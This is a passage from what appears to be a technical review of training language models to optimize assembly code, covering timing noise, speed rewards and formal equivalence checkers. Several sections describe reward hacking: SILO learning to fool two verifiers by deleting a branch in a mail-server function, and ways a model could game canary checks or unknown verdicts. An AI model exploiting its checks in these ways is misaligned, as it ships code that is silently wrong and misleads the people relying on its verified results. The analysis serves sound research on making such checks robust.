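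With the same noise, choosing among eight equally fast candidates would raise SuperCoder's average from 1.46 to about 1.68, nearly half of the reported increase. At σ = 0.2, noise alone would raise it to roughly the reported 1.93. These figures are illustrative and assume an independent error in each of the eight ratios. The effect is smaller if all eight share one baseline timing. The candidates surely also differ in real speed, so some of the increase is probably genuine.

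Choosing the fastest candidate with one set of timings, then timing it again for the published result, would solve this problem with little extra computation. A candidate that won by luck would usually lose its advantage the second time. Wei and colleagues don't say whether they did this.

### Randomly drawn programs and other machines

SuperCoder averaged 1.57 on the 200 randomly drawn programs, so the selection did not inflate its score. It is odd that the average went up, though, because a random sample of contest programs should include more that finish almost as soon as they start, and the start-up formula allows those programs only a small speedup.

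Claude Opus 4's results fit that expectation. Its passing candidates averaged 1.83 on the selected programs but only about 1.23 on the random ones. The untrained Qwen model's average barely changed, from about 1.16 to 1.18, while SuperCoder's rose from 1.48 to 1.61. SuperCoder may have learned edits that happen to suit ordinary contest programs, or the random sample may contain more long-running programs than expected. The way the programs were built or timed may also have favored its candidates. We can't tell from the averages which explanation is right, but the running times of the 200 baselines would rule some of them out.

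Both samples come from CodeNet, and the group presumably timed them in the same way, so any flaw in the timing would affect the random sample too. The random sample also doesn't show how SuperCoder would do on a database or a video encoder, whose hot loops run for much longer and are often already tuned.

Wei and colleagues caution that the model may have learned to exploit features of the machine that timed its candidates, such as cache size, so the gains may not carry over to a different machine. They report no results from a second machine. Running the same candidates on one would be simple, since it requires no further training.

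### Meta's study of rewards for speed

In July 2026, Chambon and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published the most detailed study so far of how timing errors affect this kind of training. Their models write Python programs for contest problems from scratch. The researchers count how often a model's first attempt is correct and ranks among the fastest half, or the fastest 30%, of human solutions to the same problem.

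They began with CodeContests, the dataset that also supplied SuperCoder's test inputs. Its original tests took an average of 0.088 seconds each, and 95% finished within 0.145 seconds. A busy machine can easily cause a delay of a few hundredths of a second, which on tests this short could determine which of two programs looked faster.

A language model wrote ten input generators for each problem to produce longer-running tests, and 15 candidate tests were drawn from each generator. A test was kept only if correct human solutions agreed on its output. Tests that caused too many crashes or timeouts were removed, as were problems with too few correct solutions. Of 12,275 problems, 2,723 remained, with 430,215 new correctness tests and 352,740 new tests designed to run longer. The slowest 5% of the longer-running tests took at least 1.296 seconds.

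Long tests are useful only if they separate fast programs from slow ones. Chambon and colleagues therefore required the running times of correct human solutions to vary by at least about 30% around their typical value. The original tests met this standard for at most 3.8% of problems, and the longer tests met it for 48.2%. That left 1,302 problems, 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation.

When the researchers timed unchanged programs again on the computers that were also running the training, the programs moved by an average of 41.2 percentage points in the speed ranking. A program in the fastest 10% could easily end up in the slower half. The researchers tried to correct these timings to match those from a separate, isolated group of machines, but the corrected values predicted the isolated timings worse than a simple average would have. For the rest of the study, they used the isolated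 machines, where repeated measurements moved a program's score by only about 3 percentage points.

Timings on the isolated machines also drifted as the machines' load and software changed. Chambon and colleagues corrected for this with known human solutions. The correction raised the rank correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means identical order.

The results for Qwen 2.5 7B, a model about the size of SuperCoder, show how much each change helped:

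| Reward and tests | Correct | Correct and in the fastest half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Running time added, original tests | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.3% |
| Correctness only, new tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Running time added, new tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Correct and among the fastest 30%, new tests | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

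Adding running time to the reward barely helped on the original tests. On the new tests it gave slightly faster programs but fewer correct ones. The large improvement came with the reward in the last row, which a program earned in full only if it was correct and ranked in the fastest 30% of human solutions, averaged over the tests. With the same reward, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model CWM went from 30.7% to 50.4% in the fastest half, and its correctness stayed about the same.

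The model in the fourth row had both longer tests and isolated machines, so these were not enough on their own. The form of the reward also mattered. Chambon and colleagues found that 24.3% of attempts were both correct and in the fastest half when the reward varied continuously with a program's rank, compared with 27.5% when a similar reward had only a few fixed levels. They think fixed levels filter out some timing noise before it reaches the model. They also trained with larger batches so that errors in individual timings would average out.

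Repeated training runs of the 7-billion-parameter model varied by about ±1.4 points at the end of training, much less than the gain of 13.3 points in the fastest half. Most of what the models learned was fairly mundane. The researchers had another language model compare programs from the CWM model trained for speed with programs from the one trained only for correctness. In 47% of the pairs it could classify, the speed-trained model won because of faster input and output, and in 34% because of small savings such as tighter loops. In 13%, the number of steps the winning program took grew more slowly with the size of the input. The judging model identified the faster program only 68% of the time, so these shares are rough.

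### From writing Python to rewriting assembly

The lesson about short tests applies to SuperCoder because its inputs came from the same dataset, and C usually runs such programs many times faster than Python does. A test that takes 88 milliseconds in Python may well take less than 5 in C, the range where hyperfine's default correction is least reliable. But some of SuperCoder's programs may run for much longer, because they don't all come from the same problems and the group selected them for their gains from -O3.

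The shift of 41.2 points is a change in rank, and when many human solutions have similar running times, a small timing error can move a program past dozens of them. SuperCoder's speedups are ratios of two programs' running times, so the same error would change them by only a few percent.

SuperCoder's reward could still work even though simply adding running time to the reward gave a weak result. A model that writes from scratch has to choose an algorithm before it knows how fast anything runs, and a failed attempt gives it no speed measurement to learn from. SuperCoder starts with gcc's code and can raise its reward a little by changing a few lines. Its reward uses the ratio of running time to the baseline's, which puts slow and fast problems on the same scale. It also gives no credit for speed to programs that fail a test. When Chambon and colleagues gave incorrect programs partial credit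 for speed, correctness fell from 46.2% to 35.8%.

SuperCoder's reward varies continuously with the measured speedup, a form of reward that worked less well for Meta's models. Fixed reward levels might have helped, for example by treating any speedup below 1.05 as no improvement. Nobody has tried this on assembly, and a threshold could discourage small, safe edits.

The most useful practice to borrow would be timing programs on longer inputs. Someone could time the existing candidates again on inputs large enough that gcc's version runs for about a second, alternating the two programs on an otherwise idle machine. The speedups might rise because start-up time would be a much smaller share of each run. They might also fall, because large inputs can leave a program waiting for memory, and then saving a few instructions in a loop makes little difference.

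## Stronger equivalence checks and what they cost

A test runs a candidate on one input. A formal verifier can cover every input at once by treating the input as an unknown and trying to prove, from a mathematical model of the instructions, that two programs are equivalent. Wei and colleagues write that a verifier would have made their evaluation more faithful, but that existing ones can't handle the loops and branches in their programs.

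### How a verifier compares two fragments

Many verifiers begin with symbolic execution. They step through the instructions and record what each register holds as a formula in the unknown starting values. Here is gcc's instruction for times_nine, followed by the two-instruction candidate that overwrites the caller's rbx:

```
leal (%rdi,%rdi,8), %eax      # gcc

movl %edi, %ebx               # candidate
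leal (%rbx,%rbx,8), %eax
```

Let x be the 32-bit number in edi at the start and b the 64-bit number in rbx. Sums in eax wrap around at 2³².

| | eax | rbx |
|---|---|---|
| After gcc's instruction | x + 8x | b |
| After the candidate's first instruction | unchanged | x |
| After the candidate's second instruction | x + 8x | x |

The verifier then writes down a formula stating that the outputs differ, and a program called a solver looks for starting values that make it true. If eax is the only output, the formula is

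> x + 8x ≠ x + 8x.

No x satisfies it, so the two fragments agree for every argument. If rbx is also an output, the formula becomes

> x + 8x ≠ x + 8x, or x ≠ b.

The solver can now return the counterexample x = 0, b = 1, in which the caller has 1 in rbx and the candidate replaces it with 0.

The verdict therefore depends on which outputs someone chose to compare. *EquiBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can tell if two programs are equivalent, compares x86 programs only on named output registers, ignoring memory and all other registers. By that definition, the faulty times_nine is equivalent to gcc's. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) requires the user to define by hand, for each pair of programs, which final states count as equal. The checker in *No More Translation at Runtime* (2026) compares Arm code with x86 code, so it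 also has to work out which Arm register corresponds to which x86 register.

The formulas for real code are much less obvious than these. Solvers such as Z3 can break each number into bits and search for a combination that satisfies the formula, ruling out large groups of combinations at a time. This tends to work well for additions and shifts, but 64-bit multiplications and divisions can take hours. So a verifier can also return a third verdict, "unknown", usually because it ran out of time.

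A proof also depends on an accurate model of the instructions. If the model specifies that bsr leaves its destination unchanged when the input is zero, the proof holds only on processors that behave that way.

### Why loops are harder

A branch splits symbolic execution into two paths, and the verifier compares the programs along each. A loop can create a new path for every possible number of iterations. According to *Faultless* (2026), a paper on an equivalence checker for C functions, loops and recursion make program equivalence undecidable.

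The simplest workaround is to set a bound on how many loop iterations the verifier follows. The earlier loop that counts the 1s in a number processes one bit per iteration. With a bound of 4, a verifier checks that loop only for numbers below 16, because 16 is 10000 in binary and takes five iterations. A candidate that counted only the 1s in the last four bits would pass. With a bound of 64, the proof would cover every 64-bit number, since this loop can't run for more than 64 iterations. A loop over a list that the user types in has no fixed maximum number of iterations.

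A proof for lists of any length needs an invariant, a statement that stays true each time round the loop. If gcc's loop adds up a list of integers one at a time and the candidate adds four at a time, four rounds of gcc's loop correspond to one round of the candidate's. The invariant is that after every four rounds of gcc's loop and one of the candidate's, both programs have the same total and have reached the same place in the list.

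The relation between the two programs holds at the start, when both totals are zero. If it holds at some later point, both programs then add the same four numbers, so it still holds afterwards. A solver can check this step because it contains no loop. Once fewer than four numbers are left, both programs add them one by one, so the final totals agree.

Checking an invariant is fairly easy compared with finding one. The equivalence checker also has to discover that four iterations of one loop match one iteration of the other. No method can always do this, and if the candidate uses a different algorithm, there may be no natural way to pair the iterations.

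### STOKE: tests first, proof afterwards

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) describes STOKE, a random-search superoptimizer that leaves proofs until the end because they are slow. STOKE starts from a short assembly program and makes random edits, such as changing an operand or swapping two instructions. It runs each edited program on a set of tests and scores it by the number of wrong output bits and the estimated running time of its instructions. It keeps edits that lower the score, and sometimes ones that raise it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

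Tests run fast enough for STOKE to try a huge number of programs. Only promising ones go to a validator, which tries to prove them correct. If the validator finds a counterexample, STOKE can add it to the tests. For example, a counterexample such as 4,294,967,301 divided by 10 would reject the earlier candidate that divided 64-bit numbers with a 32-bit instruction. Once added to the tests, it would also reject every later candidate that relied on the same assumption, without another proof attempt. SuperCoder runs tests but has no validator, so a wrong assumption that passes the tests goes undetected.

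The 2013 validator handled only code without loops. Churchill, Padon, Sharma and Aiken removed that limit in *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (2019). Their checker runs both programs on tests and uses the recorded states to guess which points in the two programs correspond and which relations hold there. A solver then tries to prove the guesses for all inputs, so a bad guess can waste time but shouldn't produce a false proof. The checker verified the GNU C library's hand-optimized string-length function, strlen, and 56 benchmarks in which a loop had been rewritten with vector instructions.

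### SILO and the branch that disappeared

*Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs* (Shypula, Yin and colleagues, 2022) used verifiers from both projects to train a neural network on x86-64 assembly. Its method, SILO, is probably the closest predecessor to SuperCoder.

They collected 1.61 million C functions from GitHub and generated tests for more than 100,000 of them. They kept a function only if its unoptimized and -O3 versions agreed, first according to a solver and then on random tests. That left 25,141 functions: 19,819 for training, 2,193 for development and 3,129 for the final evaluation. No GitHub project contributed to more than one group. Wei and colleagues don't describe taking this precaution with contest problems.

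The network was tiny by current standards, with three layers in each of its two halves. It first learned to turn unoptimized assembly into gcc's -O3 version, then proposed its own rewrites. Whenever a rewrite passed the checks and had a lower cost than the current target, it replaced that target, and the network trained on the updated collection. SILO therefore learned by imitation, much like the supervised version of SuperCoder, but its examples improved as training went on.

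Shypula and colleagues checked equivalence with the tests and two verifiers, the bounded one from STOKE and the one from Churchill and colleagues. They set the bound at 4 loop iterations and the time limit at 150 seconds. They estimated running time instead of measuring it, by adding up the typical delays of instructions, once for all the instructions in the function and once for only those the tests executed.

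At the end, the network wrote ten candidates for each evaluation function, and the best one counted. Shypula and colleagues then read the accepted rewrites themselves. Two authors reviewed over 80% of them, and one author reviewed the rest. They also trained a version with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO. They report percentages, from which the approximate counts follow:

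| Method | Accepted by tests and verifiers | Still correct after manual review |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating gcc only | 1.2% (about 38 functions) | 1.0% (about 31) |
| REINFORCE | 0.9% (about 28) | 0.9% (about 28) |
| SILO | 8.3% (about 260) | 5.9% (about 185) |

About 75 of SILO's 260 accepted improvements were wrong, even though they had all passed the tests and both verifiers.

The most common exploit was deleting a branch. One of the functions, smtp_is_end, does roughly this:

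```c
int smtp_is_end(const char *s) {
    return s[0] == '.' && (s[1] == '\r' || s[1] == '\n');
}
```

In the protocol that mail servers use, a line containing only a dot ends the message, and this function recognizes such a line. SILO's version still compared the first character with a dot but returned 0 whatever the result, so a mail server using it would never detect the end of a message. Both verifiers declared the two versions equivalent. When Shypula and colleagues removed the leftover jump, which did not change what the rewrite did, both verifiers correctly rejected it. Shypula and colleagues say in another version of the paper that they contacted Churchill and colleagues about the faults.

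Random tests probably missed this one because they rarely produce the input that triggers it. If each character is a random byte, the chance that two adjacent characters are a dot and one of the two line-ending characters, in that order, is 1/256 × 2/256, or 1 in 32,768.

Shypula and colleagues report that SILO learned exploits that carried over to new functions, while REINFORCE did not. REINFORCE kept improving the same five or six functions in the development set, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its samples were improvements. It may have avoided the verifiers' bugs only because it found so few improvements of any kind, real or false. A stronger learner would probably find more real improvements and more bugs in the verifiers.

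### Why 5.9% can't be set against 1.46

SILO's 5.9% is the share of functions it improved, while SuperCoder's 1.46 is the average speedup of its programs. If SILO had made each of those functions 1.2 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, its average speedup would have been about 1.01.

Converting SuperCoder's result into a share of programs improved doesn't make the comparison with SILO fair either. SuperCoder's 25th-percentile speedup was 17%, so at least three quarters of its programs ran at least that much faster. But Wei and colleagues used whole contest programs selected for their gains from -O3. SILO worked on single functions from ordinary projects, many of them only a few instructions long, where gcc may have left nothing to improve. SuperCoder's candidates also had to pass only about nine tests, while SILO's had to pass tests, two verifiers and human review. However, SILO had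 ten attempts per function and SuperCoder had one.

The two groups also measured speed differently. One of SILO's accepted rewrites subtracts 1 from a number in memory and then reads the number back, which takes fewer instructions than gcc's version. On a real processor the read has to wait for the result of the subtraction, so the shorter code could easily be no faster. An estimate built from instruction delays can leave out this wait. But the estimate is the same every time, so timing noise can't make a copy of gcc's code look faster than the original.

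### Verification inside the reward

*LLM-VeriOpt* (Fang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds a verifier, Alive2, to GRPO training. It trains a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to rewrite LLVM's intermediate code, the form a program takes inside the compiler before it becomes assembly. Alive2 tries to prove that one piece of this code correctly replaces another. Intermediate code has no preserved registers or stack pointer, which the compiler adds later, so the model has far fewer opportunities to break the calling convention.

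They trained the model on a narrow task: doing the job of LLVM's instcombine pass, which makes thousands of small local simplifications, such as merging two additions into one. Each of the 34,190 training examples was a function before and after instcombine, and they kept only pairs that Alive2 could prove correct. They tested the model on another 4,386 functions chosen the same way, so the test set favors code that Alive2 can handle.

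Most early attempts failed, and training with the verifier alone often collapsed for lack of successes to learn from. Fang and colleagues therefore trained in stages. They collected the model's early mistakes together with Alive2's error messages, and taught it to predict the error and correct its own code. The reward in the next stage was

> r = t(1 + a(1 + m)) + b.

Here t is 1 if the answer has the right format, a is 1 if Alive2 proves it correct, and m is 1 if it matches instcombine's output exactly. Otherwise each is 0. The last term, b, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the answer's text is to instcombine's. A well-formatted but wrong answer scores between 1 and 2, a proved one scores between 2 and 3, and an exact match scores 4. Unlike SuperCoder's sparse reward, this one gives partial credit, which suited a weaker starting model.

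The final stage rewards speed. With u as the estimated speedup over the original code,

> r = 0, if Alive2 finds no proof or u ≤ 1
>
> r = (min(1, (u − 1)/(U − 1)))^γ, otherwise.

U is a cap, set so that instcombine reached it on 20% of the training functions, and γ is a number above 1 that favors larger gains. If U were 3 and γ were 2, a speedup of 2 would earn 0.25 and any speedup of 3 or more would earn 1. A copy of the input earns nothing, but it earns 1 under SuperCoder's reward. The cap also limits the reward for a wrong program that the verifier accepts, so deleting nearly all the work earns no more than a large, correct improvement.

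Before training, Alive2 accepted 73.2% of the model's answers, but most of those were copies of the input. Only 16.4% were both changed and correct. After training, Alive2 accepted 3,940 of the 4,386 answers, about 90%, and only 67 were copies. It found a change in behavior in 237 and could not decide 66. The rest were mostly invalid code. Excluding copies, invalid code and undecided cases, the share of answers that changed the program's behavior fell from about 20% to about 6%.

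The final model's code was 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimized code, by geometric mean, while instcombine's was 2.39 times as fast. The model's 2.30 can't be compared directly with SuperCoder's 1.46, because SuperCoder's baseline is gcc -O3 and this one is unoptimized code. Fang and colleagues also estimated the speeds by adding up a typical delay for each instruction, so an instruction inside a loop counts once however often it runs. The model beat instcombine on 20.1% of functions and lost on 22.6%. Using whichever version of each function had the lower estimated delay gave a 17% gain over instcombine alone.

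Fang and colleagues found a couple of test functions for which Alive2 gave the wrong result, which they attribute to its bounded treatment of loops. They think such errors were rare because instcombine doesn't restructure loops and the reward didn't encourage the model to. That's plausible, but they don't report reading all the accepted functions as Shypula and colleagues did. Fang and colleagues also note that Alive2 quite often proves instcombine itself wrong, so a mature compiler isn't a perfect standard of correctness.

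### Could an existing checker handle SuperCoder's programs?

Wei and colleagues cite only the 2013 STOKE paper for their claim that existing checkers can't do this. They also describe later superoptimizers as restricted to small programs without loops, even though they cite *Sound Loop Superoptimization for Google Native Client* (2017). Aiken is an author of both cited papers, the 2019 checker, and the SuperCoder paper.

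Contest programs usually read their input with calls like scanf("%d", &n), which give the library the address of a local variable. Rose and Bansal (2024), in *Modeling Dynamic (De)Allocations of Local Memory for Translation Validation*, point out that earlier checkers for assembly, including one from 2019, assumed that programs never do this. Those checkers would therefore probably fail on many of SuperCoder's programs at the first call that reads input.

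Rose and Bansal remove that assumption. Their checker, Dynamo, compares a C function with the assembly an optimizing compiler made from it. It can handle vectorized loops, arrays whose size depends on the input, and calls to printf. It has handled functions with more than 100 lines of C and more than 200 instructions, well above the average for SuperCoder's programs. It checks the calling convention at each call, and it proves refinement, not equality. According to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026), Dynamo needs no hints from the compiler.

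Dynamo works only on 32-bit x86 code, which Rose and Bansal chose for its simpler calling conventions. It checks one function at a time and doesn't support optimizations that cross function boundaries, although gcc -O3 routinely copies small functions into main. It also pairs up the two programs step by step and requires the same calls in the same order. A candidate that replaced a checked printf with the ordinary one would fail, and one with a new algorithm probably would too. Dynamo would be most likely to succeed on candidates that keep gcc's loops and make small improvements to the instructions inside them.

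Another approach is to have the optimizer supply the proof. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents functions written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. An agent had to write a faster function and prove that it equals the original for every input, and Lean then checked the proof. The agents succeeded on 156 of 189 functions, with a median speedup of 1.12 and a geometric mean of 1.85. In one case, an agent replaced an exponential-time search with a method that builds a table of partial answers, a change that would be very hard to verify by step-by-step pairing.

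These agents can also use assumptions about the input safely. An agent may write a fast version g that is correct only when some condition P holds, and prove that it equals the original f in those cases. The program then runs

> h(x) = g(x) if P(x) holds, and f(x) otherwise,

which is correct for every x. The run-time check that LLVM adds before a short division has the same form.

Ye and colleagues worked in Lean and left out input and output, so their result doesn't transfer directly to assembly programs that read and print text. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode* is closer, since it concerns compiled code for the Ethereum blockchain. It reports that agents handled nested loops and completed the proof for every program they tried. No one appears to have published a tool that could automatically verify most of SuperCoder's 64-bit programs without modification. But nobody seems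 to have run the existing tools on these programs, so the share those tools could verify is unknown.

### Cheaper checks

A reward could include several partial checks that need no proof. Each would catch a fault that the nine tests can miss:

| Check | Fault it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate and gcc's version on fresh random inputs and compare | Using a 32-bit division for 64-bit numbers | A fault that needs a rare input, like the dot in smtp_is_end |
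| Run the tests under a memory-error detector | Reading past the end of an allocated array without crashing | An overrun that no test triggers |
| Inspect preserved registers and stack alignment without running the program | The times_nine that overwrites rbx | Wrong arithmetic |
| Require the candidate to keep the baseline's protections | Deleting a stack canary, a secret value that reveals a buffer overflow | A check that is still there but no longer works |

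Comparing programs on random inputs requires a generator that follows each problem's input format, because random text would mostly test the error handling. The generator should produce new inputs every time so that the model can't adapt to a fixed set.

The memory-error detector would have to work on executables, as Valgrind does, because detectors that add their checks while compiling C can't check assembly written by a model. Valgrind typically makes a program at least ten times slower, so it has to run separately from the timing. It should also run on the baseline, since some contest programs already contain memory errors and the candidate shouldn't lose its reward for preserving them.

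The register check adds very little overhead. A short program can follow each path from a function's entry to its return and confirm that the function restores rbx and the other preserved registers. The program can also track each change to rsp to confirm that the stack is aligned at every call. The check should apply only to functions that other files can call.

A function with a stack canary checks before returning that the secret value is unchanged, because writing past the end of an array on the stack usually alters it. Deleting that check saves a little time and doesn't change what the program prints on ordinary inputs, so the tests would miss it. A rule that such protections must stay can easily leave a loophole. If it only counts the canary instructions, a model could keep them and jump around them. Compiling the baseline without these protections would be simpler, because the model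 would gain nothing by removing them. The speedup comparison would be fairer, but this wouldn't help anyone who wants to keep the protections.

These checks fit naturally before a verifier. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) describes a sequence that discards code with syntax errors, compares checksums of the results, and then tries tools such as Alive2. When no proof succeeds, it adds checks that run with the program. These take back some of the speed that the optimization gained, but they allow an unproved candidate to be used.

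### Time, unknown verdicts and exploits

The computing time seems manageable. SuperCoder's training produced 7,872 candidates. Running two verifiers on each for SILO's full 150 seconds would have taken about 27 days on a single processor core. Running all 32 checks for a batch of 16 in parallel would have added at most about 20 hours to training. Candidates that failed the tests wouldn't need a proof, which would reduce the time further. GRPO would need several times as much computing time.

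The unknown verdicts are a bigger problem, because the reward has to assign them some value. Suppose that a correct rewrite has a speedup of 1.5 and the verifier can prove 40% of such rewrites. If an unknown verdict earns 0, the average reward is 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. Copying gcc's code earns 1, so the model would learn to copy. If an unknown verdict earns the full speedup, the model gets paid for wrong programs that are hard to check. Paying 1 for it, as if the user had kept gcc's version, gives

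> 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2,

which still favors trying. But the model would be drawn to the kinds of rewrites that the verifier can prove, and some of the best optimizations may not be among them.

A model can learn to exploit any check used in its reward. Ye and colleagues cite an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the GPU programs that one optimization system had accepted. Adding a second verifier didn't prevent exploitation in SILO, perhaps because both verifiers came from the same research group and shared a weakness in handling jumps. Lean is harder to exploit because it only has to check a finished proof, and a relatively small piece of code does the checking. It can still accept a proof of the wrong statement, such as one that omits a register the caller needs.

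A verifier is more trustworthy if it was not used in training, because the model has had no chance to learn its bugs. SuperCoder was trained only against tests, so this applies to every existing verifier. Running two verifiers with SILO's time limit on the 190 candidates that passed would take at most 16 hours on one core. Many verdicts would probably be "unknown", but each counterexample would be an input that someone could run to confirm the fault.
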